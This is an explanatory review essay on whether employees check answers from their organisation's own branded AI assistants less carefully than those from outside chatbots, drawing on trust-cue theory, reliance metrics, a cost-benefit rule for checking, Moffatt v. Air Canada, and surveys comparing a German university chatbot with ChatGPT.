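# In-House AI Output and Institutional Authority: Whether Staff Check It Less, and What Restores Checking

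## What an in-house AI system is and how much checking its output deserves

An in-house AI system is one that an organization offers its own people under its name or through its internal channels, whoever built the underlying model. Many employers and universities now run one, and their staff often use public chatbots as well. Suppose an employee of an insurer wants to know how long the company must keep the records of a customer's complaint. The employee asks both the company assistant and a public chatbot, and gets the same paragraph from each, which gives the period as five years. The paragraph is equally accurate in both places, but the employee may still have a reason to check one copy less than the other. If the company assistant took its answer from the current records policy and the public chatbot answered without access to it, the company assistant's answer has better evidence behind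 it. If both run on the same commercial model and neither can open the policy, they differ only in branding, which gives the employee no reason to check the company assistant's answer less.

People may not draw that distinction. Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (2025), in *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, found that people who used both their German university's chatbot and ChatGPT trusted the university's more, although both usually ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It is less clear whether people also check such a system less. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on AI tools that organizations offer to customers, patients, students and employees, and concluded that there is not yet enough evidence to tell whether these tools reduce scrutiny compared with search engines or other ordinary sources. Checking less is a problem only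 if it means checking too little, which depends on how accurate the system is, how much work a check takes and what errors it catches.

### What can stand behind the company's name

The simplest in-house system is a vendor's model behind a company interface. The university in Hannig and colleagues' study built one whose default model Microsoft supplied from a data center in Sweden. The university designed the interface in its own style with its own name on it, made it available only on its internal network, and kept the chats out of model training. These changes protected users' privacy but gave the model no new knowledge, because the university did not retrain it and the model's only standing instruction was to be a helpful assistant. The university also set the temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is, to zero. That makes answers more repeatable, whether they are right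 or wrong.

Other in-house systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches company documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes its answer from those passages. Vendors now sell products with connections to company files built in. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that Uber was giving more than 30,000 employees ChatGPT Work, an agent that can draw on Google Drive, Gmail and Slack.

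Retrieval can change accuracy a great deal, because it can supply facts that no public system has. Blanchard and colleagues add the condition that the system be "properly designed", and the design can fail in several places. The search may return last year's policy, or the model may misread this year's. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested how well four models handled six kinds of paperwork common in financial firms when they had the right document. Every model extracted fixed fields, such as a fund's fee, without error. Deciding whether a closing balance matched a list of transactions, and by how much it was off, was much harder, with an average accuracy of 79.9%. Accuracy on that task ranged from 31.9% for one open-weights model (one whose files anyone can download) to 98.6% for a closed commercial model. An employee who sees only the company's interface may not know which of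 the two is behind it. Most of Ahuja's test documents were synthetic and tidier than real ones, so real paperwork would probably produce more errors.

An organization can also train a model itself, usually by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an existing model on the organization's own text. This may improve performance on the organization's tasks, but the model may also still reflect an old policy after the policy has changed. Only tests on those tasks, not the fact that the model was trained in-house, can show whether the training helped.

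The employee would need to know the answer's provenance, meaning which model and sources produced it, which channel it came through, and who, if anyone, checked it. The employee usually has trust cues instead, which are anything a user can perceive and treats as a sign of trustworthiness, such as a logo, a login page or a citation. Some cues are informative, such as a citation that leads to the current policy. Output has borrowed authority when it gains credibility from the organization presenting it and not from evidence that it is correct.

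### Doubting, checking and relying

Scrutiny means doubting that an answer is right and checking it. Verification is the checking part, which means comparing the answer with another source, and it can fail. The insurance employee might doubt the five-year figure, open the records policy, read the clause for sales calls by mistake and be satisfied with the answer. Reliance means letting the answer affect what one decides or does. A colleague might accept the figure without doubting it but never use it because the customer withdrew the question, and so show neither scrutiny nor reliance. Blanchard and colleagues found that nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, while few measured doubt directly, so researchers infer much of what they believe about scrutiny from what people did in the end.

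Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability, so that a person accepts right answers and resists wrong ones. But trust is an attitude and a poor guide to behaviour. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that a person may trust a system highly without assessing its advice, or distrust it and have to use it anyway.

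Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice, or on its absence, instead of looking for and weighing other information. The standard definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes in a discussion of hiring software, distinguishes two kinds of mistake. A person makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, and an error of omission by missing a problem because the system did not flag it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with medical students, counted accepting a false alert as a commission error and overlooking a prescribing mistake as an omission error. In the insurer's office, an employee would make a commission error by deleting a file after five years because the assistant gave that figure, if the policy requires seven. An employee would make an omission error by failing to notice that a complaint also needs reporting to the regulator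 because the assistant did not mention it.

Two standard measures assess whether people rely on the right advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kuehl and colleagues, 2023) proposed them, and *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) gives explicit formulas. A participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice and then answers again. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the participant adopts the AI's advice, counting only cases where the participant was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which the participant keeps their own correct answer, counting only cases where they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

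A participant who starts out wrong in 50 cases where the AI is right, and switches to the AI's answer in 45 of them, has a RAIR of 90%. If the same participant starts out right in 20 cases where the AI is wrong, and keeps their answer in 5, their RSR is 25%. This person benefits from good advice but usually follows bad advice too. Someone who accepted everything would score 100% on RAIR and 0% on RSR, so RAIR alone can make blind acceptance look like skill.

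Both measures fit office work imperfectly. They require the person to answer before seeing the AI's advice, but people often ask an assistant because they do not have an answer. They also leave out cases in which the person and the AI are both wrong, where an outside source would be most useful. A high RSR does not show that anyone checked, because a person can resist wrong advice from memory without opening a source.

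### When a check is worth its cost

Checking everything would catch the most errors, and for many answers it would cost more than the errors do. A simple rule compares the two. Let p be the chance that an answer contains a consequential error, d the chance that checking catches the error, L the loss if it gets through, and c the cost of the check. Using the answer unchecked has an expected loss of p × L. Checking costs c and still lets some errors through, for a total of c + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is therefore cheaper when

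**p × d × L > c**

Suppose, using invented figures, that a check costs $15 of an employee's time and catches three in four errors (d = 0.75), and that each uncaught error costs $1,000. The threshold error rate is then p = 15 ÷ (0.75 × 1,000), or 2%. At that rate, 100 checks cost $1,500 and catch 1.5 errors on average, which saves $1,500. The employee should check only when the error rate is above 2%.

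The rule treats a check as all or nothing and leaves out the time needed to repair any errors found. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, includes repair time and treats checking as a search of variable length. In one example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and a missed error takes up 600 minutes later. Checking then saves time only when more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Above that rate, the best checking time in Lijo's formula rises slowly, from about 9 minutes when 5% of drafts are wrong to about 12 minutes when 10% are.

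The threshold also depends on who bears the loss L. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to give a task to an AI and how hard to check the result, while the institution bears its own losses. A rational worker can still check less than the institution would want. In the $15 example, if an error costs the company $1,000 but the employee bears only $400 of it, the employee's personal threshold is 5%. Even without bias, the employee then leaves every answer with an error chance between 2% and 5% unchecked, at the company's expense.

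People seem to judge roughly whether checking is worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people compare the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), an interview-style study of chatbot users, a quarter of participants described basing their checking on the consequences an error would have for them. One participant checked only answers that seemed wrong or unclear, which is a weak strategy because a chatbot's errors can be as fluent as its correct answers.

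An internal label should change how much an employee checks only if it changes p, d, L or c. An employee who checks less when none of these has changed is acting on a p that is too low. Lijo calculates the effect when a worker believes that the AI errs a tenth as often as it does. With the figures above and a true error rate over about 8.5%, the worker finishes each task about 12 minutes sooner, but the total time, including what someone later spends on the extra errors, rises by 33.5 minutes. Believing that the AI errs ten times as often as it does adds only about 7 minutes. These results come from a model and nobody has measured them in an office, but they suggest that an employee who is unsure how good the company assistant is should lean towards checking.

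Suppose, again with invented figures, that a department's staff receive 1,000 answers, 40 of which contain an error, and that a check catches three in four errors. If staff check 60% of the answers, and check right and wrong ones equally often, they catch 18 errors and miss 22. If the same answers arrive under the company's name and staff check only 40%, they catch 12 errors and miss 28. At the earlier prices, the 200 skipped checks save $3,000, but the six extra errors cost $6,000. If the in-house system had made only 10 errors, the same drop in checking would have saved $3,000 and cost $1,500 in extra errors, so staff would have been right to check less.

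A logo is also a weak guide because it appears on every answer. At best, an employee can infer from it how reliable the answers are on average, but not which ones are wrong. In Ahuja's results, when the tool stated no confidence, reviewers had no basis for choosing what to skip and would have had to review all of its output. When the tool had to cite its sources and state a confidence for each item, a reviewer could skip about half, and in 17 of 20 configurations the remaining errors stayed within 1% of items. On summaries of real filings, however, the stated confidence was almost useless for identifying which claims were correct.

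### When less checking is justified

In-house output most clearly deserves less checking when the system quotes a current internal policy that outside systems cannot access. A public chatbot asked about the insurer's complaint records can base its answer only on what insurers usually do, and might be wrong 20% of the time. A company assistant that quotes the relevant clause might be wrong 1% of the time. With the 2% threshold, the employee should check the chatbot's answer but can reasonably use the assistant's without checking.

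This holds only if the policy is in force, covers the case and contains the words in quotation marks. In Ahuja's tests on real filings, about 7 or 8% of the passages that the tools cited did not occur in the filing. Ahuja's software found these by simple text matching, and a company could check every quotation the same way before an employee sees it. The assistant also has this advantage only when the quoted text answers the question. If the employee asks whether the five years run from the complaint or from the settlement, and the clause leaves it open, the model has to interpret the clause. If the next question is about tax law, the assistant may have only the vendor's model to rely on, and its answer then deserves as much checking as the public chatbot's.

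Good access to internal documents can even justify checking more often. A link that opens the policy at the right clause might cut the cost of a check from $15 to $1. The threshold then falls from 2% to about 0.13%, so a quick check is worthwhile for nearly every answer that matters.

An organization can also justify checking less by auditing the system's drafts and recording the errors. In Lijo's example, it would need 352 consecutive audited drafts without an error to show with 95% confidence that the system's error rate is below the 0.85% threshold. The drafts have to come from the same kind of task, so a clean record on complaint summaries would not justify ending checks on contracts.

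## Why an organization's name makes output look checked

Few employees will ever see an audit of the assistant they use. The insurer's employee sees the company's logo above the chat window and remembers logging in with a company password. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, explain how people form beliefs about quality from cues like these. Their Trustworthiness Assessment Model adapts psychological theories of how people judge each other. People can't observe another person's extraversion directly, so they infer it from a colourful wardrobe or a talkative manner, and are sometimes wrong. Users must likewise infer an AI system's trustworthiness from cues, so their impression (perceived trustworthiness) can differ from the system's real quality (actual trustworthiness).

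A system's actual trustworthiness is how well it meets a user's standards for a particular task, so it depends partly on the user. In one of the paper's examples, a novice might reasonably accept a system that is 85% accurate because it does better than the novice would alone, while an expert might want 95%.

An impression is accurate only if the cue behind it is relevant, which means it varies with the quality in question, and if the cue is available to the user, who notices it and gives it the right weight. Suppose the insurer's IT department tested the assistant on 200 questions about the records policy and found six wrong answers. That result is highly relevant, but it helps nobody if IT keeps it in a private folder or behind a small link that staff overlook. An employee who does find it might still wrongly assume that it also covers questions about tax. Everybody sees the logo, but it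 has little relevance because the company could put it on a good model or a bad one.

Schlicker and colleagues draw on earlier experiments but do not test their theory in the paper. In some of those experiments, lay people's impressions depended more on a few experiences of their own than on results from large-scale testing. Staff might therefore give less weight to published test results than to a handful of answers that seemed fine.

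### What common cues show

*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) uses the term "prominent irrelevant trustworthiness cues" for signs, like the logo, that shape people's trust without reflecting the model's qualities. The paper also accepts that evidence from outside the model's development, including from an organization's own processes, can be relevant. A company's endorsement is relevant if it is based on a suitable test. The table applies this reasoning to six cues that are common in in-house systems.

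| Cue | What it shows | What a user may wrongly infer | When it bears on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | The organization offers the system | The organization stands behind each answer | The organization puts its name only on systems whose answers it has tested |
| Login page | Outsiders cannot get in | The answers come from inside the organization | Logging in gives the model access to internal documents |
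| Corporate design | Someone adapted the interface | Someone adapted the model too | Almost never |
| Access to internal documents | The model can receive passages from them | This answer rests on the right passage | The answer links to a passage that is in force and covers the case |
| The word "approved" | The system met some standard | The standard was accuracy | The approval included tests on the same kind of question |
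| No warning in the chat | The designer left it out | Errors are rare | The designer left it out because tests found few errors |

Hannig and colleagues used the Trustworthiness Assessment Model to predict how people would see their university's chatbot. They reasoned that the logo would make the system look university-approved, and that users would then be less critical of it. They also expected the placement of the warning to matter. ChatGPT showed a reminder below the prompt box that it can make mistakes, while the university's chatbot showed a warning only on its login page. But the survey compared the two chatbots as wholes, so it cannot show which of these cues, if any, made people trust the university's more.

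### Trust carried over from the organization

Someone who trusts a bank may trust the bank's chatbot for that reason alone. Researchers call this trust transfer. In *An Initial Model of Trust in Chatbots for Customer Service*, Nordheim, Følstad and Bjørkli (2019) surveyed 154 people who had just used one of four Norwegian companies' chatbots. When asked what made them trust the chatbot, 146 gave a meaningful answer, and 25 of those (17%) mentioned the company behind it. One wrote that they trusted the service provider and so expected the chatbot to reflect its credibility. More people, 41, mentioned its correct or relevant answers.

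These are people's own explanations, and people do not always know why they trust something. A regression in the study also estimated how strongly each of seven factors was associated with trust, holding the others constant. Reputation had almost no association with trust (a standardized coefficient of 0.01, against 0.31 for the chatbot's perceived expertise). This is little evidence for or against trust transfer, because "reputation" meant what other people thought of the chatbot, and Nordheim and colleagues had no measure of trust in the company to include. Their participants were customers, mostly new to chatbots, and the study predates today's language models.

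If trust does transfer, people who trust an organization more should favour its tool over an outside one by a wider margin. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, found a similar pattern among 405 Chinese users of both domestic and foreign AI. People with more trust in the country's institutions favoured DeepSeek, a Chinese model, over ChatGPT by a wider margin, especially in emotional trust. The survey was correlational and its respondents were mostly young. DeepSeek is also made by a company, not the government, so the finding may reflect national origin more than the effect of an institution's name on a tool.

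Hannig and colleagues' survey, the evidence closest to the workplace, however, found no sign that trust in a university explains why people trusted its chatbot more than ChatGPT. People who trusted the university more also had more trust in both chatbots, by about the same amount. The researchers suggest that some people may be more trusting in general. With 116 people in this comparison, the study could have missed a small effect. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (2022), a review, similarly reports that trust in an AI system depends partly on the organization behind it but is not just a stand-in for trust in the people who built it. People who lose trust in an algorithm may also lose trust in the organization.

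Whether trust in an organization justifies trust in its AI's answers depends on what people trust the organization to do. Research on trust commonly separates ability, benevolence and integrity. An employee who believes that the insurer means well and keeps its promises has some reason to expect that it will not misuse their chats, but that belief is no evidence that the model can read a retention clause correctly. Trust in the insurer supports trust in the answer only if the insurer is good at choosing, testing and maintaining AI systems, and a firm can settle claims very well without that skill. People may still let one good quality influence how they judge the others. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026), a conceptual paper, lists this halo effect among the biases that chatbots can trigger.

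### The inference that someone has already checked

An employee may reason that the company would not offer a tool without checking it first. Schlicker and colleagues call the signs that support this inference secondary cues, because they come from another person's assessment of the system rather than the system itself. Examples include a certification label and a speech by the chief executive in favour of the tool. Such cues save a great deal of work, since most people have neither the time nor the expertise to evaluate an AI system themselves. But whoever made the assessment may have used different standards from the employee's. In the paper's example, senior managers might judge a system by whether it promises to raise profits or cut costs.

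Suppose the insurer's vendor reports its model's average score on a general test. The IT department asks where the vendor will store the data, and the legal department reviews the contract. The insurer then announces an "approved AI assistant" on its intranet. They have all done their jobs properly, but nobody has asked the assistant about the records policy. An employee who takes "approved" to mean that its answers are reliable is assuming something that nobody involved in the approval would have vouched for.

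Approving an AI tool for privacy or security is useful and often easier than establishing its accuracy. But that approval does not make a false answer less likely, and neither do the data protections on the university's chatbot.

Some evidence suggests that people take management's support for an AI as a sign that it has been vetted. *Trust in AI* (2024), a review, describes manufacturing research in which top managers' support raised trust by acting as an endorsement that the AI was qualified. In *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce*, Ali, Rodríguez Velázquez and colleagues (2026) studied a new human resources search tool at a technology company with more than 300,000 employees. They conclude that staff sometimes trusted the tool's answers because they came through an approved company platform. Their most direct evidence is one interviewee's remark that people "innately trust things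 internally". That is one employee's impression of colleagues, and the study did not test whether removing the company's name would have made anyone more careful.

An employee can reasonably infer from a system's approval that its answers are accurate if someone tested the version staff now use on the same kind of question and would have withheld approval had it failed. The employee can find this out by asking what the approval covered. If nobody can say, the approval should not change how much the employee checks for accuracy.

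### The assumption that it knows the organization's facts

People may also expect a company assistant to know the company's rules, as a colleague in the right department would. That expectation is reasonable if the assistant can open the current rules, but users may not know whether theirs can. Hannig and colleagues gave participants a five-question test about the university's chatbot. One item falsely stated that the chatbot offered models trained by the university. Only about a fifth of the people who used both chatbots got all five answers right.

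The tool that Ali and colleagues studied drew on internal documents. When it found enough material, it wrote an answer with links to its sources, and otherwise it only listed search results. But its answers depended on what the company had written and how well those documents were maintained. Interviewees and survey respondents described articles with missing tags and information scattered across several pages. The researchers also point to outdated articles and poor adaptation to local conditions. For example, such a tool could accurately summarize the German leave policy for an employee in Spain, who would need the Spanish one. Staff sometimes blamed the AI for a poor answer when the documents were at fault.

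None of these studies measured whether people check less because they assume a system has inside knowledge. An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same answer under the same logo and telling only one group that the system had searched company files.

### The safety of having followed the official tool

An employee might also leave an answer unchecked without thinking it especially accurate. If it turns out to be wrong, "I used the assistant you gave us" is a better excuse than "I asked a chatbot I found online". This motive, defensibility, comes from the employee bearing a smaller share of the loss.

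In the earlier $15 example, an employee who bore $400 of a $1,000 loss had reason to check only when the chance of an error was above 5%. If using the official tool cuts the employee's share to $100, that threshold rises to 20%, while the company's stays at 2%. Telling this employee that the assistant is wrong 10% of the time would make no difference, because the employee may already know it.

Defensibility is the least tested of these explanations. Schlicker and colleagues come closest when they note that behaviour that looks like trust can reflect time pressure or conformity. Surveys of trust would miss this motive because it can reduce checking without changing trust. To test it, researchers would need to vary who takes the blame for a mistake and record who opens the source.

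The excuse may also fail. Blanchard and colleagues cite courts in several jurisdictions that sanctioned lawyers for filing documents with AI-invented citations. The courts treated these as failures of professional verification and did not accept the tool's error as an excuse. Those cases do not settle how an employer would treat an error made by its own AI assistant, but a professional who relies on this excuse is taking a risk.

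### When relying on an official channel is reasonable

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) dealt with this question for a customer. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page on the site, where Air Canada stated that the policy did not cover requests made after the trip. Moffatt booked his flights at full fare and applied for the reduction within a week of the first booking. Air Canada refused, although one of its representatives later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

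Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right information elsewhere on the site. Rivers answered that Air Canada had not explained why the other page was inherently more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He found that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part was accurate and the other was not, and had relied on the chatbot reasonably. He also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in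 damages.

The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada has limited legal weight. It came from a British Columbia tribunal that handles small claims, and Business Law Today notes that it was not a court decision. In a post to a legal mailing list, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so the case may not have involved a language model.

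The tribunal's reasoning about reliance is still persuasive. Air Canada sets its own fares and publishes both the chatbot and the web page, so a customer could sensibly expect either one to give its rules correctly. A customer who got the same answer from an unrelated chatbot would have had much less reason to rely on it. But the tribunal decided who should pay for the mistake, not whether a check would have been worth the effort, and an answer that a person may reasonably rely on can still be worth checking. If opening the link had taken a dollar's worth of Moffatt's time and was certain to expose the error, it would have been worth opening whenever the chance of an error was above about 0.15%.

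Employees are only sometimes in Moffatt's position. A claims handler who drafts a letter with the company assistant may be responsible for checking it, and probably has access to the policy. An employee who asks an HR tool about their own parental leave is more like an airline customer, because the employer wrote the rules and runs the tool. Yet at the company Ali and colleagues studied, the employee responsible for the AI product described giving staff a standing message: "You can use AI, but the risk is on you." The same person wondered how to get people to use it on those terms.

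An employer that promotes a tool may lead staff to think its errors are rare, which gives them a reason to check less. If the employer also disclaims the tool's answers, staff bear more of the loss from any error they miss, which gives them a reason to check more. Ali and colleagues did not measure which has more effect on checking. The disclaimer does not make the answers more accurate, and an employee who takes it seriously may go back to asking HR.

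## Studies that compare in-house systems with outside ones

If an organization's name makes output look checked, people should trust an in-house system more than an outside one and check it less. In the German university survey by Hannig and colleagues, people who used both the university's chatbot and ChatGPT trusted the university's more, but they did not report being any less careful with it.

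### More trust, but no less reported caution

The survey ran from March to May 2025, a few months after the university launched its chatbot. Of the 526 respondents, 116 used both chatbots at least once a month, 70 used only the university's, 217 used only ChatGPT, and 123 used neither that often. The 116 who used both rated each chatbot on the same statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). About a fifth of them were students, and most of the rest were research or administrative staff, so the result is more relevant to workplaces than one might expect from a university survey.

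Four statements measured trust, covering general trust and the chatbot's perceived ability, integrity and benevolence. Three measured how often people noticed hallucinations (false claims that sound plausible), and three measured caution about them, including whether people checked important information against outside sources.

| Average score, 1 to 5 | University chatbot, dual users | ChatGPT, dual users | University chatbot, its only users | ChatGPT, its only users |
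|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.60 | 3.08 | 3.33 | 3.27 |
| Perceived hallucinations | 3.23 | 3.85 | 3.40 | 3.75 |
| Privacy concerns | 2.38 | 3.61 | 2.47 | 3.17 |
| Caution about hallucinations | 4.18 | 4.13 | 4.29 | 4.10 |

Among dual users, the trust gap was 0.52 points, or 0.73 standard deviations, which is fairly large for a survey of this kind. The gap in perceived hallucinations was about as large. The gap in caution was only 0.05 points, in the opposite direction from what the researchers had predicted. If there were no true difference in caution, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 19% of the time (p = 0.19).

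The largest gap was in privacy concerns, and users had good reason for this view because the university kept their chats out of model training. People with fewer privacy concerns also tended to trust each chatbot more, so some of the extra trust may have been trust in how the university handled data. That kind of trust is no reason to check answers less, which could help explain why caution stayed the same.

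### Other explanations for the trust gap

The trust gap almost disappears among people who used only one of the chatbots. Those who used only the university's rated their trust in it at 3.33, compared with 3.27 for those who used only ChatGPT, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59). If the university's name alone raised trust, it should have done so among these users too.

Selection could have hidden the effect here. People who use only ChatGPT may have stayed with it because they trust it, while people who had doubts about it may have started using the university's chatbot as well. Dual users did trust ChatGPT less than its exclusive users did. The questionnaire may also have produced part of the gap among dual users, since people who rate two things in a row may exaggerate the difference. The university's survey software could not vary the order, so everyone rated the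 university's chatbot first, and the researchers could not test whether this mattered.

The two chatbots also differed in more than name. ChatGPT offered web search, file uploads and voice input, which the university's chatbot lacked, and 87% of dual users were on ChatGPT's free plan. Only ChatGPT showed a warning during chats, which might have lowered its trust score regardless of which chatbot it was compared with. People used the university's chatbot almost entirely for work or study, but used ChatGPT about as much for private purposes as for work or study. Hannig and colleagues asked them to consider only work and study when responding, but bad answers to private questions could still have affected their opinion of ChatGPT.

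The researchers could rule out model switching as an explanation for the pattern. The university's chatbot let users choose other models, and 41% of dual users had done so at some point. But the 68 who said they had never switched from GPT-4o showed the same pattern, with trust at 3.60 against 3.09 and caution at 4.20 against 4.19.

Trust carried over from the university does not clearly explain the gap either. For each extra point of trust in the university, the gap grew by an estimated 0.07 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.10 to 0.23. The interval is wide partly because the researchers found only 116 dual users, when they had planned for 250.

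The survey of DeepSeek and ChatGPT users in China is a more distant comparison, but it did find a gap that grew with trust in institutions. Huang and colleagues separated cognitive trust, the belief that the system is competent and reliable, from affective trust, which is closer to an emotional bond. They measured institutional trust with questions about the government and its handling of AI. DeepSeek's lead in affective trust was 0.09 points on a five-point scale among people with low institutional trust and 0.43 among people with high institutional trust. In cognitive trust, DeepSeek was 0.02 points behind in the low-trust group and 0.19 ahead in the high-trust group. For each extra point of institutional trust, DeepSeek gained roughly 0.22 points on ChatGPT in affective trust and 0.14 in cognitive trust. Both figures fall inside the German survey's interval, so the two results do not clearly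 conflict.

DeepSeek's average lead in cognitive trust, which has more bearing on checking, was small (3.58 against 3.50, d = 0.13). Its lead in affective trust was larger (3.44 against 3.18, d = 0.38), but one statement used to measure it was about willingness to share one's emotional state with the chatbot, and a person could agree with that and still look up every fact. The Chinese survey did not measure checking. It also compared two different models, so some of the difference may reflect how well each one worked for Chinese users.

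### Fewer errors, or fewer errors noticed

People who used both systems thought that the university's chatbot hallucinated less than ChatGPT. They may have been right, or they may have checked it less and so missed more of its errors. To find out which, Hannig and colleagues asked both systems 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The university's chatbot gave 25 false answers and ChatGPT gave 19. The researchers suggest that users may be underestimating the errors of the university's chatbot, perhaps because of its branding and lack of a warning.

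Fifty questions are too few to show that one system is more accurate than the other. Two systems with the same true error rate would differ by six or more wrong answers about a quarter of the time. A question-by-question comparison would be more sensitive, since both systems answered the same questions, but the difference would still pass the usual 5% threshold only if ChatGPT got no question wrong that the other system got right.

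A second, much larger test, HaluEval, instead measured how well a model recognizes hallucinated answers. On 10,000 examples, the university's chatbot was right 71.9% of the time and ChatGPT 70.1%. People most often used the chatbots to review or improve a text, and neither test is much like that, so the tests don't show which system made more errors in daily use.

Users may also have seen more of ChatGPT's errors because of how they used it. About 67% of dual users searched for information with ChatGPT, compared with 53% with the university's chatbot, and searching for facts creates more chances to encounter false ones. Dual users also tended to use ChatGPT more often, but the researchers found no significant evidence that frequency of use explained the gap.

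People who noticed more hallucinations also reported more caution, especially with ChatGPT, where the correlation was 0.32. Seeing errors may make people more cautious, but people who are already cautious will also find more errors. A survey taken at a single point in time cannot separate these effects, so people may have noticed fewer of the university chatbot's errors because they were checking it less.

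### How well the survey measured caution

Only one of the three statements about caution was about checking. The other two were about deciding when to use the chatbot based on how much accuracy mattered, and adjusting prompts to get more reliable answers. Someone who checked the university's chatbot less but worded prompts for it more carefully could have the same caution score for both systems.

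The answers to the three statements were not very consistent with each other. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the items on a scale agree, was 0.40, and researchers usually want about 0.7. The average score was also above 4 out of 5, which suggests that users either were very careful or liked to describe themselves that way. People who answer the same question twice within a few minutes may also repeat their first answer to be consistent.

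The result for self-reported caution is fairly precise. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 standard deviations less caution with the university's chatbot than with ChatGPT to 0.30 more, so a large drop in self-reported caution is unlikely. People who trusted a chatbot more also did not report being noticeably less careful with it. The correlation between trust and caution was −0.06 for the university's chatbot and −0.05 for ChatGPT, and correcting for the unreliability of both scales brings these only to about −0.1.

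This counts against the assumption that people who trust one system more than another also check it less. It does not show that people check both systems equally, because nobody recorded what they did. Hannig and colleagues call for experiments and for data on behaviour, such as whether users verify an answer.

### Source checking inside one company

Ali and colleagues studied a company's new AI search tool for human resources (HR) questions and had some records of behaviour. An older HR search system without AI answers stayed in use alongside the new tool.

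In a survey of 25 employees, 13 (52%) said they never or rarely clicked the sources shown with an AI answer. Even if those 25 had been a random sample of the workforce, the true share could be anywhere from about 31% to 72%. The researchers also caution against reading a skipped source as a sign of trust, because some employees already had what they needed from the answer. For example, someone who asks which form to fill in may skip the sources because they will soon find out whether the form was right.

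The company's search logs provide only weak evidence to the contrary. They cover 1,226 searches with the new tool over two weeks in six countries, and the tool displayed an AI answer in 343 of them. Employees clicked on a result more often when an AI answer appeared. But the figures by country imply that about 86% of the AI answers went to the Netherlands, where employees clicked in 66% of all searches, compared with 48% in Saudi Arabia and 49% in Egypt. The higher click rate may therefore reflect differences between Dutch employees and others, or the kinds of questions they asked. The logs also counted a click on any result, and could not show whether anyone read the page or compared it with the answer.

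The interviews suggest why an employee might skip a check, though the interviewees disagreed about whether people do. The interviewee who said colleagues innately trust internal tools also thought that people were trusting AI too much. Another said, "I will not sell my house because of an AI answer", and reported also consulting managers, colleagues and family. Six of the ten interviewees had helped to introduce or run the new tool, so they may have described how they expected other employees to behave more than what they had seen.

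Both systems in this study belonged to the company, and employees trusted them about equally (3.92 for the new tool and 3.72 for the old one on a five-point scale). The study offers possible reasons why people trust a company channel, but it has no outside system for comparison. Thirteen of the 25 employees ignored the sources, and perhaps as many would have ignored ChatGPT's.

### The comparison that is still missing

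Blanchard and colleagues wrote in a June 2026 review that "the field has yet to produce" evidence that organization-backed AI reduces scrutiny. Of the 18 studies in their table, only six looked at verification and two at doubt. The researchers in those studies varied features such as explanations, source links, expressions of uncertainty and politeness, but none varied the name of the organization offering the tool.

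The baselines in the review, such as search engines, also differ from the one in the German survey. A person might check the company assistant less than a web page but as much as ChatGPT. The cause would then be AI in general, not the company's name. Only a comparison between an in-house AI and an outside AI can isolate the effect of the company's name.

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), an experiment published a month after the review, comes close in method. In it, 162 people in the United States worked with one of six language models on three creative tasks. Beforehand, a third of them read an accurate description of their model, a third read a description of a better model, and a third read a description of a worse one. Before starting, people who had read about a better model rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, against 4.79 among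 those who had read about a worse one. The gap narrowed with use but did not close. The quality of the finished work depended on the model people actually used, not on the description.

A label can therefore change people's opinion of a system, and the effect can last after they have used it. The label may also affect how much they rework the output. When people were asked to invent funny acronyms, those who had read about a better model than the one they used handed in text about twice as close to the model's wording. But that group also used weaker models on average, because a model can be oversold only if it is weaker than its description, so the label may not be the whole cause. The label also described the model's ability, not who offered it, and a funny acronym contains no facts to check.

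*Verified, not generated* (2026) is more relevant to the idea that people check less when they think someone inside the organization has already checked. In a university course, AI-written study materials were labelled as verified by an expert, and students' accounts suggest that they relied on the label instead of checking for themselves. This was fairly reasonable, because they knew the verifier from tutorials and the verifier had done the work. The paper points out that such a label can remain after the checking has become cursory, for example when the amount of AI material grows faster than the time allowed for review. A company logo has no checking behind it from the start if nobody has tested the answers. However, the students were describing their own behaviour, and they did not compare the materials with the same text from an outside source.

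As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have labeled the same AI answers as in-house in one condition and outside in another, and recorded who checked them.

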